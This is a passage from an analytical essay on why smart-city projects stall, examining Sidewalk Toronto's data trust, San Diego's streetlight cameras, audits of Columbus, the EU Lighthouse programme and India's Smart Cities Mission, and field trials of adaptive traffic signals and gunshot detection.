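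Waterfront Toronto had a narrow mandate. It could hold land, plan parks and find private partners, but it could not borrow money or raise revenue, and the city council kept control of zoning. Its founding law was written when redevelopment meant flood defences and housing, and it did not mention data.

In March 2017 the corporation asked for an "innovation and funding partner" for Quayside, a 12-acre site. It wanted a sustainable neighbourhood with jobs and affordable housing. It also asked the partner to help create the legal frameworks for privacy and data sharing, a request that later became a central complaint in court.

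Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google founded in 2015, had never developed a neighbourhood. Its 200-page proposal included buildings that could change use during the day, robots to carry rubbish through tunnels, and sensors in walls and concrete. The company offered $50 million towards the project. Blayne Haggart, a political scientist who followed the project closely, believes this money was the main reason it beat Siemens, a more experienced bidder. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced the partnership that October.

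Toronto's quick procurement caused trouble later, although procurement usually appears in this debate as a cause of delay. Ontario's auditor found that Sidewalk Labs employees had met Waterfront Toronto before the tender opened, and that neither the corporation's board nor the mayor's office had meaningful time to review the deal. The selection criteria stayed secret. Opponents could therefore argue that the contest had been unfair even before any discussion of sensors began. Using AI to draft tender documents faster would not cause this problem, but skipping review to save time might.

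The project also grew. The tender covered 12 acres, but in its proposal Sidewalk Labs already envisaged developing all 800 acres of the waterfront. Its 1,500-page master plan, published in June 2019, described a district of 77 hectares (about 190 acres), roughly sixteen times the tendered site, with Quayside as the first phase. Residents who had been told about one neighbourhood now had to decide about a much larger part of the waterfront.

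The two parties released no details of their agreement for nine months, and Botero Arcila reports that even then they published only a four-page summary. In February 2019 a group of residents launched a campaign called #BlockSidewalk.

### A data trust without a legal basis

In October 2018 Sidewalk Labs tried to settle who would control the data by proposing what became the Urban Data Trust, an independent body that would approve or reject every plan to collect data in the district's streets, parks and publicly accessible buildings. Any organisation that wanted to install a sensor, including Sidewalk Labs, would first have to file a risk assessment. Nobody would own the data, and anyone could use data stripped of names and other identifying details.

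The plan was better thought out than its reputation suggests. Botero Arcila considers it in line with the best research on data governance at the time, though she notes that no city has yet made such an intermediary work. But Sidewalk Labs' adviser Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, resigned that same month. She wanted every company in the district to remove personal identifiers from data as soon as it collected them. According to RICS, a professional body for surveyors, she left when the project's leaders decided not to make this compulsory.

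The trust also had no basis in Canadian law. Ontario's privacy commissioner, Brian Beamish, wrote to Waterfront Toronto in September 2019 that "urban data" was not a legal category and that Sidewalk Labs' definition left out sensitive information people gave to apps and websites. He said a trust could add protections for personal data but could not replace the existing rules.

Those rules were difficult to satisfy in a public street. If Sidewalk Labs was acting commercially, federal law generally required meaningful consent, which nobody can get from every passer-by. If it was working for the city, Ontario law allowed it to collect personal information, even with consent, only if a statute expressly authorized it, the information was for law enforcement, or a lawful activity made it necessary. Beamish also warned that, because their powers overlapped, the trust might approve a sensor that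 his office later found unlawful, perhaps after a company had installed it.

Engineers could blur faces, encrypt files and delete recordings, but only legislators could give a private trust the authority to decide what was lawful.

The Canadian Civil Liberties Association went to court in April 2019. It argued that Waterfront Toronto had no power to make privacy policy and, even if it did, could not delegate that power to a company. The association wanted the court to declare the agreements invalid and the project to start again once governments had written proper rules. Waterfront Toronto replied that the alleged harms were speculative, because the plans still needed the city's approval and would have to comply with federal and provincial rules.

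Botero Arcila thinks it would be a stretch to read data policy into the corporation's powers, but she finds its reply partly convincing because no one had yet collected any data. The association dropped the case after the project ended, and no judge ruled on it. The lawsuit therefore shows that a legal objection can add uncertainty, but not that the project was unlawful.

By the end of October 2019, Sidewalk Labs had agreed to return to the original 12 acres, abandon the trust, follow existing privacy law and store the data in Canada. It withdrew on 7 May 2020 without ever explaining how the remaining sensors could comply with that law.

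### Why Sidewalk Labs left

The company's chief executive, Daniel Doctoroff, cited "unprecedented economic uncertainty" from the pandemic, as The Conversation reported. He also mentioned Toronto's property market and said the 12-acre project no longer made financial sense unless the company gave up core parts of the plan. Few of the project's critics accepted this as the full explanation.

The most popular alternative explanation is privacy. In *Lessons From a Failed Tech Urbanist Dream* (Governing, 2025), former Indianapolis mayor Stephen Goldsmith says that the plan collapsed under concerns about what Google would do with data on people's daily lives. *Why government supported smart city initiatives fail* (Sengupta and Sengupta, 2022) says that most citizens disapproved of the project. That conflicts with a poll, reported in February 2019 and cited by Botero Arcila, in which 55 percent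 of Torontonians supported the project, 17 percent opposed it and 29 percent had no opinion. Opinion may have changed after the master plan appeared four months later. But the campaign against the project had already begun when the poll came out, so the opposition became powerful without majority support.

Opposition to the Toronto project grew because nobody could tell campaigners who would control the data. Waterfront Toronto had no authority to decide, the city was little involved, and Sidewalk Labs could offer only promises. The longer the question went unanswered, the more suspicious the project looked. Politicians had little reason to defend it, and Botero Arcila observes that the mayor could support it without taking responsibility for it. On this account, privacy opposition slows a project more when governance is weak.

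More consultation might not have solved this. Cavoukian told RICS that Sidewalk Labs did not consult the public much. Sengupta and Sengupta say consultation was substantial, and the company's exhibition had attracted about 11,000 visitors by mid-2019. Both could be right if people had many chances to speak but little assurance that anyone would act on what they said. Sengupta and Sengupta want written agreements between developers, governments and community groups to make a company's promises binding.

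Botero Arcila herself blames the lack of a legal framework. She accepts that fear of surveillance drove the politics, but argues that better privacy law and a more accountable public body could have made the project trustworthy. The lack of a framework explains why the argument lasted so long. It explains the withdrawal less convincingly, because a determined government could have changed the law, and she admits in a footnote that giving the city a leading role might not have won over the opponents.

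The journalist Josh O'Kane, who covered the project for two years and wrote a book about it, stresses misunderstanding between the partners. In *What cities can learn from Sidewalk and Toronto's failed city*, a 2022 interview in Tech Brew, he says that Sidewalk Labs mistook Waterfront Toronto for a single office that could settle everything. Changing privacy policy required the federal government, changing zoning required the city, and the building code involved both the city and the province. Better communication would have revealed the problem sooner, but the project would still have needed all three governments. O'Kane also says that Alphabet, the parent company, was increasingly pressing Sidewalk Labs to make a profit.

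These explanations are more compatible than their supporters suggest. Opposition and legal doubts helped force the project back to 12 acres. Designing tunnels, sensors and software costs nearly as much for a small site as for a large one, so the smaller site left fewer buildings to pay for that work. The pandemic then threatened the income from those buildings. On this reading, the five frictions weakened the project and financial problems then ended it. This is an inference, because Sidewalk Labs' accounts for the project are not public, but it fits the order of events better than any single cause.

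Later events on the site support part of this account. In 2022 Waterfront Toronto chose new developers for Quayside, whose plan emphasised affordable housing and green space instead of sensors. So the pandemic had not made the land worthless, and may only have made 2020 a bad year to commit money. But the digital technology did not return to the plan when the market recovered.

The Canadian rules that defeated the Urban Data Trust would hardly affect an AI that uses a vibration sensor to predict when a pump will fail, because the sensor records nobody. Botero Arcila cites research by Alina Wernick and colleagues in which smart-city developers saw more legal risk in technology that deals directly with individuals, such as sensors in public places, than in technology that manages infrastructure. Privacy opposition should therefore slow AI that watches streets much more than AI that balances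 a power grid. Smart meters fall somewhere between, because a household's electricity use can reveal when people are home.

### Private compounds

O'Kane suggests that Sidewalk Labs might have done better if it had bought land and then asked a government to change particular rules. Many property developers already do roughly this. *The Rise of the Smart Compound*, a July 2026 working paper by Stefaan Verhulst, describes gated estates around Cairo and in Ho Chi Minh City that developers sell with home automation, entry by phone app and central energy management.

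A single owner starts without old equipment and also avoids most of the fragmented authority that troubled Toronto. A compound's manager can replace a system without waiting for a public budget, a tender or a council vote. Residents consent to data collection when they sign the sale contract, and privacy opponents have less chance to organise because people who dislike the terms can buy elsewhere.

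Verhulst says that public and private projects lie along a continuum. A Singaporean state agency built the Punggol Digital District and runs it on one integrated platform. A public owner can therefore have the same advantage as a private one if it controls the whole project, so control by a single organization seems to matter more than private ownership.

The speed has drawbacks. Residents usually can't vote out the developer, and no outside regulator routinely checks what it does with their data. Compounds also rarely try to exchange data with the city around them, so the frictions move to the estate's boundary, and a metropolis could end up with dozens of advanced estates whose systems cannot work together.

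Verhulst argues mostly from how compounds are organised. He ends with a list of research questions and does not measure whether compounds install systems faster or whether those systems save anything. Songdo also gives reason for caution, since it fell behind schedule even though Cisco had nearly exclusive control of the digital network. But if advanced AI arrives soon, private estates, ports and factory sites are plausible places for it to run physical systems first. A forecast that counted such sites could predict adoption correctly but still be quite wrong about how much of it happens in cities.

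### San Diego's streetlights

San Diego had little difficulty buying its sensors. In December 2016 the city council approved a deal worth about $30 million with a General Electric subsidiary for thousands of energy-saving street lamps, along with about 3,200 sensor units that contained cameras. The city wanted to reduce its electricity bill and collect data on traffic, parking and air quality.

In August 2018 detectives investigating a killing in the city centre realised that a nearby streetlight might have recorded it. Police then used streetlight footage in hundreds of investigations, including murders and serious road accidents. The council had never voted on this use, and most residents learned about it only in 2019. A coalition of community groups began campaigning for public control of surveillance. Some of its members came from neighbourhoods where residents already felt heavily policed.

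In September 2020 Mayor Kevin Faulconer ordered the sensors switched off until the city had rules for them. The council adopted an ordinance on surveillance technology in 2022. Before buying or using such technology, a department would have to publish a policy on its use and a report on its likely effects, submit both to a new Privacy Advisory Board of residents and experts, and get the council's approval.

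In 2023 the police proposed 500 streetlight cameras combined with automatic licence-plate readers. The advisory board recommended that the council refuse, but the council approved the plan that August. Early in 2024 it narrowed the ordinance, which had turned out to cover many routine tools. The police regained streetlight cameras about three years after the mayor's order, with fewer cameras than before but more powerful software.

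Privacy opposition had a different effect in San Diego than in Toronto. Sidewalk Labs faced objections before it had built anything, when it had little to lose by withdrawing. San Diego had already paid for its network, and the police could point to crimes it had helped to solve. The campaign won a pause and a set of rules, but not a permanent ban. This may be the more common outcome where a system has a powerful user who can show results. A three-year delay is serious for a forecast of AI diffusion, but it is much shorter than a delay of decades.

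By 2023 the argument was about crime, and the original purpose, collecting traffic and parking data, played little part in it. This fits Baykurt's poor verdict on San Diego, quoted earlier. A city can keep a smart-city device for a use it never planned while the promised benefit fades, so a count of the cameras on lamp posts in 2024 might wrongly suggest that San Diego's programme had succeeded.

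AI makes such changes of purpose easier. A software update can enable a camera bought to count cars to read number plates or search for a man in a red jacket. A council that votes only on purchases would not review that update. If councils respond by requiring approval for every new use, they will catch the kind of change that San Diego missed, but they will also delay harmless ones, such as using the same camera to count bicycles. This source of delay could grow as AI improves.

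### From single cases to a general claim

Case reports put events in order, so they can show how a friction works in a way that a survey asking officials to rank their obstacles cannot. Companies complained about Songdo's costs before the recession, and Sidewalk Labs accepted a smaller site in Toronto before the pandemic, so neither the recession nor the pandemic was the only cause of the projects' problems. In San Diego, the dates also show how long a delay lasted.

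Case reports don't reliably show how common a friction is. Sidewalk Toronto inspired a book, a Harvard Business School case study and much scholarship because Google's sister company was involved and the project collapsed. A town that bought better traffic signals and had no trouble is less likely to be written about. Academic research may lean the other way. Verhulst reports that reviews of the smart-city literature find more attention to supposed benefits than to failures. Sengupta and Sengupta cite a review in which many of the claimed effects, good and bad, were hypothetical. Nobody knows how large either bias is, so we can't assume that they cancel out.

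The four main cases also differ too much to average. Songdo and Masdar were property ventures that needed residents and tenants, Sidewalk Toronto never got past planning, and San Diego's sensors worked well enough that the police wanted them back. Together the cases support the claim that non-technical causes can stop or delay a smart-city project, but not that the five frictions are usually the cause, because money and demand caused so many of the problems in the new cities and probably a fair amount in Toronto. A better estimate needs groups of projects chosen before their results were known, as in the federally funded programme in Columbus, Ohio.

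## Audits of public programmes: Columbus, the European Union and India

Funders usually choose a programme's projects before anyone knows which will succeed. Auditors later have to account for all of them, so a heat store at a Dresden power plant counts as much as a neighbourhood that Google's sister company abandoned.

Some selection bias remains, because cities compete for this kind of money. Columbus beat 77 other American cities, and Indian cities won their places in a national contest. The winners are probably better organised than the average city, so their results would overstate what a typical city could achieve. But funders also wanted novelty, so the winners attempted harder projects than an ordinary city would. The reviewers were not equally independent. The European Court of Auditors is a separate EU institution, India's parliamentary committee questioned a ministry but relied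 on the ministry's figures, and Columbus assessed itself.

### Columbus

In 2016 Columbus, Ohio, won $40 million in the US Department of Transportation's Smart City Challenge. A foundation set up by Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, added $10 million, and Smart Columbus' *Columbus Delivers Community Impact Through the Smart City Challenge* (2021) puts the city, state and county contribution at another $19 million. The city promised apps for fares and parking, Wi-Fi kiosks for planning journeys, driverless shuttles and connected trucks, with a focus on its poorest neighbourhoods. It planned 15 projects, cut the list to nine and finished with eight.

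American rules are designed to slow such projects down. A city that spends federal highway money on such technology has to define its requirements, compare designs and purchasing methods, choose standards and tests, and decide who will run the system afterwards. Columbus won the award in June 2016, but the shuttles did not carry passengers until February 2020 and the kiosks did not open until that July. The programme's final report appeared in June 2021, so the city had less than a year to show that the kiosks were useful.

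The last project to be dropped was a common payment system, which would have let a traveller pay for a bus, a scooter and a taxi from one account. Such a system requires every operator to change how it takes money and to agree on who pays for refunds and fraud, whereas a journey planner needs only data from each operator, such as timetables and vehicle locations. The payment system probably needed more agreement between organisations that Columbus did not control than anything else in the plan.

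Few people used what the city did build. About 1,100 people downloaded Pivot, the trip-planning app, according to the final report as cited in AMPO's *6 questions with smart columbus on lessons since programs conclusion*, an interview by an association of American transport planning bodies. That is about one download for every 800 residents, and some of those who downloaded the app may never have used it to travel. According to *us smart city didnt get much smarter*, an unsigned web article citing the same report, between July 2020 and March 2021 people used the six kiosks to plan eight trips, and the shuttles averaged four miles an hour, about walking pace.

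The pandemic explains some of this, since few people were planning bus journeys in 2020. But even if it cut kiosk use by nine tenths, normal use would have been only 80 trips in nine months, or about three trips per kiosk every two months. A more likely explanation is that most potential users carried a phone. The shuttles failed before the pandemic had spread widely in Ohio. About two weeks after they started, a passenger fell from a seat when one stopped suddenly, and federal regulators suspended passenger rides on the manufacturer's shuttles nationwide. The shuttles returned that summer to deliver food parcels. Columbus had also made most of its cuts to the project list well before 2020.

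Smart Columbus declared the programme a success in June 2021, saying that no other city had deployed such a wide range of new transport technology in five years. That claim may well be true, and it is consistent with the usage figures because it concerns deployment rather than use. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between deployment and diffusion applies almost exactly to Columbus.

Parts of the programme outlasted the grant. In the AMPO interview, the Smart Columbus team said the mobility apps and the connected-vehicle network, which lets cars exchange signals with junctions, would stay available. The organisation became an "innovation lab" and moved on to electric vehicle fleets and home broadband. Its broadband pilot had enrolled 25 families out of a target of 300.

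Columbus is therefore a poor example of good technology that institutions held back. Planning and procurement took years, but that delay cannot explain why so few people wanted the app once it was available. Such weak demand matters to an AI forecast only where the AI needs willing users. Software that schedules pump repairs needs a maintenance manager to accept it, but the public doesn't have to download anything.

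### The European Union's Lighthouse projects

The European Commission designed its main smart-city programme to test replication directly. Between 2014 and 2020 it selected 18 "Lighthouse" projects. Each paid two or three cities to demonstrate new technology and recruited at least two "Fellow" cities to copy what worked. EU grants totalled €381 million. The projects involved 48 demonstration cities, 72 Fellow cities and 515 other partners, in consortia of 22 to 53 members.

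The European Court of Auditors' *Smart cities* (2023) covers all 18 projects. The auditors read the grant agreements and progress reports, questioned the coordinators, spoke with 15 cities and surveyed the participants. Only 20 demonstration cities and 20 follower cities answered the survey, and the auditors interviewed no residents, so their account of public opposition comes from officials. Their findings on delivery are better supported because they come mainly from the records of the nine projects that had closed by the end of 2022.

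Those nine delivered most of what they had promised. The cities deployed 77 percent of their solutions as planned and another 15 percent in a changed form, and had not fully deployed the remaining 8 percent when the projects ended. Digital systems, such as sensors and data platforms, went to plan most often, at 84 percent, and energy systems, such as boilers and insulation, least often, at 72 percent. The digital result lends some support to premise 2, that the main causes of underdelivery were not technical.

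Seven of the closed projects had records detailed enough for the auditors to check results against targets. They met or exceeded about two thirds of the targets and partly achieved the rest, notably those for energy savings and carbon emissions. However, each consortium had set its own targets and chosen how to measure them, so one that promised little could do as well on this test as one that achieved a lot. The Commission had set no figures for the programme as a whole, and the auditors could not add the results together.

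Three quarters of the projects met resistance or indifference from residents. Taxi drivers opposed an app that would have tracked their positions to reduce congestion, because they distrusted the company behind it and disliked how it would handle their data. The same privacy objection would apply to an AI dispatcher. More often, residents had practical objections. In a low-income district of Utrecht, families cared more about schools, cheap food and safety than about energy-saving technology, and tenants elsewhere blocked renovations that they expected to raise their rents.

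In Trento, red tape had already delayed the publicly funded renovation of three apartment blocks when the Italian government began offering a 110 percent tax credit for energy-saving work. The credit was a better offer than the project's, so some owners took it and chose more conventional renovations, and the project's work stopped.

The auditors call the delays substantial. Nine projects asked for extensions of 6 to 18 months, averaging about ten, on top of a planned five years or so. The project dates in the audit allow a rough check on how much of the delay the pandemic caused. Three projects were due to finish before it began, and two of them finished on time while the third took six more months. Nine were due to finish between December 2020 and September 2022, and eight of those needed extensions. The other six were not due until late 2023 or later. Three is a tiny sample, but ordinary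 problems with procurement, permits and partners seem to have added months rather than years to these projects. Part of the reason may be that the grant's end date gave everyone a motive to finish.

Cities achieved far less after the demonstrations ended. Demonstration and follower cities had each replicated less than a quarter of the closed projects' planned solutions, both overall and in every field the auditors examined, and in one category the share was below 7 percent. Yet the demonstration cities that answered the survey planned to replicate 59 percent of their solutions, and 90 percent of follower cities intended to copy at least one.

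Money was a key obstacle. The programme paid for demonstrations but not for copying them elsewhere. The Commission was running or supporting more than 50 initiatives relevant to urban development, but it did not direct cities to other possible EU funding. It offered an online marketplace to introduce cities to investors, which by the time of the audit had matched about 130 projects with more than €610 million, but no Lighthouse or Fellow city had found a private investor there. Project coordinators and city officials told the auditors that some solutions were still too immature to attract funding. This counts against premise 2, because an investor who turns down an unproven heat pump network is responding to the technology.

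A low replication rate doesn't always mean failure. Cities run demonstrations partly to find out what not to copy. Copying also takes years, so some of the gap will have closed since 2022. Vienna's electric car-sharing scheme for social housing could not survive without its grant and lost its car supplier, but the housing company and other operators later opened it to more people and found another supplier. The scheme now covers its costs, which an audit that stopped at the end of the grant would have missed.

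### India's Smart Cities Mission

India's programme was much larger. The government launched it in June 2015, chose 100 cities over the next three years and committed 480 billion rupees, which states and cities were to match. Kashmir Life's *Jammu Kashmir's Smart City Mission Nears Completion, Only Six Projects Pending* (2026) reports that, according to figures the government gave parliament, 7,790 of 8,064 projects nationwide (97 percent) were complete by March 2026.

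The list of projects changed greatly over time. The table combines those totals with earlier ones from *Smart Cities Mission* (2024), a parliamentary evaluation by the Standing Committee on Housing and Urban Affairs.

| | Projects | Value (billion rupees) |
|---|---|---|
| Planned in the cities' proposals | 5,151 | 2,050 |
| Taken up by December 2023 | 7,970 | 1,704 |
| Completed by December 2023 | 6,419 | 1,251 |
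| Completed by March 2026 | 7,790 | 1,563 |

Cities took up more projects than they had planned, but the average project was little more than half the planned size. Raipur planned 72 projects worth 39 billion rupees and took up 340 worth 17 billion. The projects completed across the mission are worth 76 percent of the value of the original proposals, and less after inflation, which is still respectable for a public works programme but well below 97 percent.

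The ministry's most senior official told the committee that the ministry had gone through the struggling cities' lists and replaced projects they could not finish with ones they could. The official said that a city with a year left that had not begun its sewers should choose something else. This was sensible administration, but it means the completion rate partly measures how well officials predicted what they could complete. Projects that cities financed through other government schemes made up over a third of the value completed by December 2023, and some of these projects might have gone ahead without the mission.

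Much of the work was also not "smart" in any strong sense. *Smart Cities*, a column in the magazine *Open*, lists 713 kilometres of cycle tracks and 1,320 public-space projects among the visible achievements, along with more than 84,000 security cameras. Cycle tracks do not have to interoperate with other systems, so a forecaster who took India's 97 percent as the success rate of integrated smart-city projects would be using the wrong reference class.

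To remedy weak governance, the mission had each city set up a special-purpose company, owned half by the state and half by the municipality, to plan, build and run its projects. The official told the committee that this worked where the company or the municipality had capable engineers. Elsewhere the company existed mainly on paper. It chose projects, handed them to other departments and then could not monitor them. He blamed poor performance in the worst of the ordinary cities mainly on the constant transfer of chief executives, some of whom left within six months. The committee recommended a fixed minimum term for chief executives.

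When the committee asked whether a shortage of money explained the unfinished projects, the ministry answered that the main cause was a lack of ability to carry them out. Pasighat, a small town in the north-east, had neither contractors nor labour. European cities reported the opposite. The ministry's answer bears on premise 4, about whether AI can remove the obstacles. AI could help an understaffed city write estimates and tenders, which the ministry listed among the missing skills, but it could not supply Pasighat with people to lay pipes.

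Private money was scarce in both places. Indian cities expected public-private partnerships to supply 21 percent of the funding and got 6 percent. Half of the cities had no partnership projects. The five frictions alone probably don't explain this, since investors also need revenue and most street sensors don't earn any.

### Command centres after the money stops

The most integrated part of India's mission is the command and control centre, where staff use data from sensors and cameras across the city to monitor traffic, waste, water and emergencies. All 100 cities have one. The government's Press Information Bureau says the centres are operational and served as war rooms during the pandemic.

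An operational centre may still do very little. The ministry's "maturity" framework covers how many departments a centre links and whether it has procedures for fires or floods, but cities use it to assess themselves. Neither the completion totals nor the parliamentary evaluation shows how often a centre's data changes what a department does, so, as in Columbus, there is little evidence of use despite a precise count of installations.

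Running costs are a more immediate problem. Outside contractors operate the centres, and the mission included five years of operation and maintenance in the project cost. The central budget ended with the mission on 31 March 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *SCM's 7,741 Projects Amounting To ₹1,55,386 Crore Completed*, and that June the ministry advised states on how to keep the centres going. Officials had told the committee that perhaps a third of the cities had an excellent business plan for their centre. Bhopal and Ahmedabad, for instance, take a share of traffic fines. That income may keep the centres running, but it gives them a stronger reason to detect traffic offences than to find leaking pipes.

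### How procurement and incompatibility do their damage

A public buyer has to fix its specification before bidding starts, but people often learn what they need from a system only by using it. Columbus promised street kiosks in 2016 and opened them in 2020, by which time they had little to offer anyone with a smartphone. A private firm might have dropped the idea after a month's trial, but a city that has won a competition with a list of projects has to explain every change to it.

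Such departures caused delays in the European projects, which needed 73 amendments to their grant agreements, about four each. In two thirds of the projects, at least one amendment took between six months and two years from first discussion to approval. Cities sometimes suspended their tenders and companies held back their equipment while they waited, and the auditors warn that the technology could become obsolete in the meantime.

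In India, by contrast, a 2019 advisory let cities change their projects as long as they kept to the spirit of the contest. The ministry credits this flexibility for much of the mission's completion rate, but it also let cities replace large projects with small ones. Even with faster tendering, programmes would still have to choose between strict rules, which tend to produce outdated systems, and loose rules, which tend to produce systems that are easy to build.

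The problem is worse for AI than for kiosks, because developers replace their models within months. A tender that names a model will be out of date before the city signs the contract. A buyer can avoid this by specifying a result, such as fewer burst mains, and letting the supplier change the model. But a regulator who approved one version then has to decide whether the approval covers the next. Some utilities will skip the tender, because a supplier they already use will add AI to its product in an update. That could make AI spread much faster than smart-city technology did, with less scrutiny.

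Interoperability takes more work as a city links more systems. Linking ten systems directly to one another requires 45 connections, but only ten if they all use a common data format. The format has to come early to save this work, but in India the ministry was still listing standardised data formats as part of an action plan after cities had begun running their centres. A city cannot easily replace a contractor that builds all the connections and also operates the centre, because a rival would have to learn or rebuild everything. This vendor lock-in also affects single-purpose devices. For example, many early British smart meters stopped sending readings when the household changed supplier.

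None of the three reviews measures lock-in, so any estimate of how much it contributed to the problems is a guess. If AI can write the data converters, as proponents of the fast view expect, building 45 connections becomes a small expense. But a supplier could still refuse access to its data or void the warranty on equipment that outside software controls. A buyer who foresees these problems can forbid both in the original contract.

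The lesson about lacking a budget after the grant applies less well to AI. City governments often install technology with a grant and then have to cover the running costs from taxes, which would be harder for AI with a monthly fee. But water and power companies collect bills, so if AI saves them more by reducing leaks than it costs, they can keep paying for it without a ministry's help. In many countries, though, a regulator decides how much of the saving they may keep.

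### Pilots and replication

The European audit is the best evidence for the common claim that pilots work and replication fails. The cities deployed over nine tenths of their planned solutions in some form but replicated less than a quarter. The comparison is a little unfair, because the original projects had five years of funding, while the copies had no dedicated funding and sometimes only months to be made. When the auditors wrote, the Commission had no plans to assess replication properly once every project had finished. They asked it to do so, with a target date of 2026.

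Columbus doesn't fit the pattern, because several of its projects did not work even as pilots. The programme left other cities little to copy apart from a transport trial for pregnant women, which had a control group.

India is an exception to this pattern. An official told the committee that the command centres had started "from zero", and within nine years all 100 cities had one, including towns that struggled to build much else. The central government wanted the centres and paid for a large part of them. Europe's low replication rate is therefore at least partly the result of a decision to fund demonstrations without ensuring that other cities copied them. A government determined to put AI into every municipal control room could probably do so within a decade, and sooner if the control rooms already exist. India's ministry once proposed extending the centres' services to other cities of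 more than 200,000 or 300,000 people, but by 2026, Kashmir Life reports, the government had no plan to expand the mission.

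## Field trials and comparisons between cities

Field trials can show what a count of India's command centres cannot, which is whether the centres speed up traffic, provided that researchers measure the same outcome with and without the technology. If a technology worked where cities installed it, something other than poor performance must explain its slow spread. Better AI might remove the obstacle if the technology didn't work.

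### Adaptive traffic signals

Ordinary traffic lights follow a timing plan that an engineer bases on traffic counts, which may be years old. The plan sets how long the full cycle lasts, how much green time each approach gets, and how long after one junction the next turns green, so that a line of cars can pass through several junctions without stopping. An adaptive signal detects approaching vehicles with cameras, radar or sensors in the road, and its software adjusts the timings to suit them.

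Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute built one such system, Surtrac, and installed it at nine junctions in Pittsburgh's East Liberty district in 2012. Each junction works out its own plan without a central computer, sends its neighbours a forecast of the traffic it is about to release, and repeats the calculation as often as once a second. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A decentralized signal system pilot showed overall improvements* (2013) gives average improvements of more than 25 percent in travel time, speed, stops and waiting over twelve routes. The department later credited the pilot with 40 percent less waiting and 20 percent lower emissions.

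Surtrac's developers ran that test themselves. A later evaluation on a corridor of 23 junctions compared traffic with the system on and off, using cars fitted with GPS and commercial data on vehicle speeds. Drivers stopped less often, and westbound journeys became quicker in both rush hours, but the gains varied with the street, direction and time of day. Adaptive signals also help less where the old timing plan was good, so a city that retimes its lights every year should expect smaller gains than Pittsburgh's.

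The adaptive signal system Surtrac worked, but such systems still control only a small share of American junctions. One likely reason is that detectors are expensive to install and maintain at each junction.

Google's Green Light removes that expense because it requires no roadside installation. According to Google Research's *Green Light*, it models traffic from the driving data that Google Maps already collects and recommends new timings to the city's engineers. An engineer must approve each change, whereas Surtrac controls the lights directly. Applying an accepted recommendation can take as little as five minutes, according to Google (2025).

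The published results are encouraging but weak. Google reports a potential for "up to" 30 percent fewer stops and 10 percent lower emissions at junctions, based on early numbers. The City of Boston analysed hundreds of junctions with Green Light from April 2024, retimed 114 of them, and reported up to 33 percent fewer unnecessary stops at certain congested ones. An "up to" figure describes the best junction, so Boston's statement would be true even if one junction improved by a third and most of the others hardly changed. Google and Boston are also partners in the scheme, so neither is an independent judge of it.

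Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* explains that Green Light also aims only to reduce how often private cars stop, and that Google picked test junctions without bus lanes, cycle lanes, trams or busy pedestrian crossings. Seattle reversed one change because it brought no net benefit, and engineers in Manchester often ignored Green Light's advice. A more capable model could account for buses and pedestrians, but somebody would still have to decide how much to delay drivers to shorten pedestrians' waits.

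Green Light is nevertheless a useful test of premise 4, the claim that AI can neither remove the frictions nor avoid them, because it avoids most of them. Vancouver signed up without competitive bidding, can leave on 60 days' notice, and doesn't have to give Google its existing timing plans, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026). There is no old equipment to replace and no data format to agree on. If those frictions were the main obstacle to better signals, Green Light should have spread quickly. It did spread quickly within Boston, reaching 114 junctions in about a year, but it has spread slowly between cities. Google counted 18 cities in May 2025, and Daily Hive counted about 20 in July 2026. Google may be limiting how many cities it takes on, or cities may not want fewer stops for cars badly enough to ask, but competitive bidding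 was not the bottleneck.

### Gunshot detection

By contrast, cities bought a lot of gunshot detection technology before anyone had shown that it reduced crime. Microphones on poles and rooftops pick up loud bangs, and software compares their signals to locate the source. In ShotSpotter, the best-known system, the vendor's staff then listen to the recording, usually for less than a minute, and alert the police if they think it was gunfire. *Surveillance Technologies and Constitutional Law* reports that the technology covered 779 square miles in 2020. Type Investigations (2024) reported that ShotSpotter alone covered more than 1,100 by 2024.

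The largest evaluation took place in Chicago, where coverage grew from about 3 square miles in 2012 to about 136 in 2018. Connealy, Piza and colleagues (2024), in *Staggered deployment of gunshot detection technology in Chicago, IL*, used difference-in-differences. Suppose shootings fall from 100 a year to 80 in a district with sensors, and from 90 to 75 in a similar district without them. In a before-and-after comparison, the sensors appear to have prevented 20 shootings. But shootings in the other district fell by 15, so the difference-in-differences estimate is that the sensors prevented only five. In Chicago, the researchers compared each sensor district with a weighted mix of areas that had resembled it beforehand, and repeated this for eleven phases of installation.

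Connealy and colleagues found that gunshot sensors had no effect on fatal shootings, non-fatal shootings, other serious gun crimes or emergency calls about gunfire, though police did recover more illegal guns. They found only nine earlier evaluations of whether the sensors prevent crime, and most of those detected no change in crimes with confirmed victims. One exception, a study in Cincinnati, found 46 percent fewer gun assaults in the areas with sensors. In Kansas City and St. Louis, calls about gunfire fell but shootings and other violent crime didn't. Residents may phone less often once they know the sensors are there.

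The sensors did speed up the first report. *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago*, a Vital City article by one of the evaluators, reports that alerts in Kansas City came a median of 93 seconds before the first emergency call. Officers also stopped closer to the scene. But the article also cites research by Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares, who found that after Chicago installed the sensors, dispatchers sent officers about a minute later than before, and the officers arrived nearly two minutes later. The most likely reason is that the alerts kept patrols busy.

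In June 2023, New York police responded to 940 alerts from ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system. They confirmed 13 percent as shootings, judged 5 percent unfounded, and could not confirm whether anyone had fired in the other 82 percent. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* estimates that officers spent 427 hours that month on alerts they did not confirm. Officers reached ShotSpotter alerts 1 minute 38 seconds faster than emergency calls about outdoor gunfire, while publicly available data had suggested they were five minutes faster.

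The vendor, now called SoundThinking, advertises 97 percent accuracy, as quoted in ASIS International's *NYPD Officers Responding Unconfirmed Gunshots*. This conflicts less with New York's 13 percent than it appears to, because the 13 percent counts only confirmed shots. An unconfirmed alert may be a firework, or it may be a real shot whose shooter picked up the casings and left. The share of June 2023 alerts that were correct could therefore be anywhere from 13 percent, if no unconfirmed alert was a real shot, to 95 percent, if all of them were. The police department did not track whether later evidence changed its initial findings, so the actual share is unknown.

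New York's contract made the problem worse by measuring performance as the number of alerts sent divided by the sum of those alerts and the shootings that the system had missed or dismissed, with a target of 90 percent. Under this formula, false alerts raise the vendor's score. In Manhattan in February 2022, the company sent 105 alerts and failed to report 30 shootings, so it scored 78 percent. Another 165 alerts would have brought it up to the target even if all of them had been false. There is no evidence that the company sent extra alerts to raise its score, but a city that buys AI under a similar formula would be rewarding false alarms.

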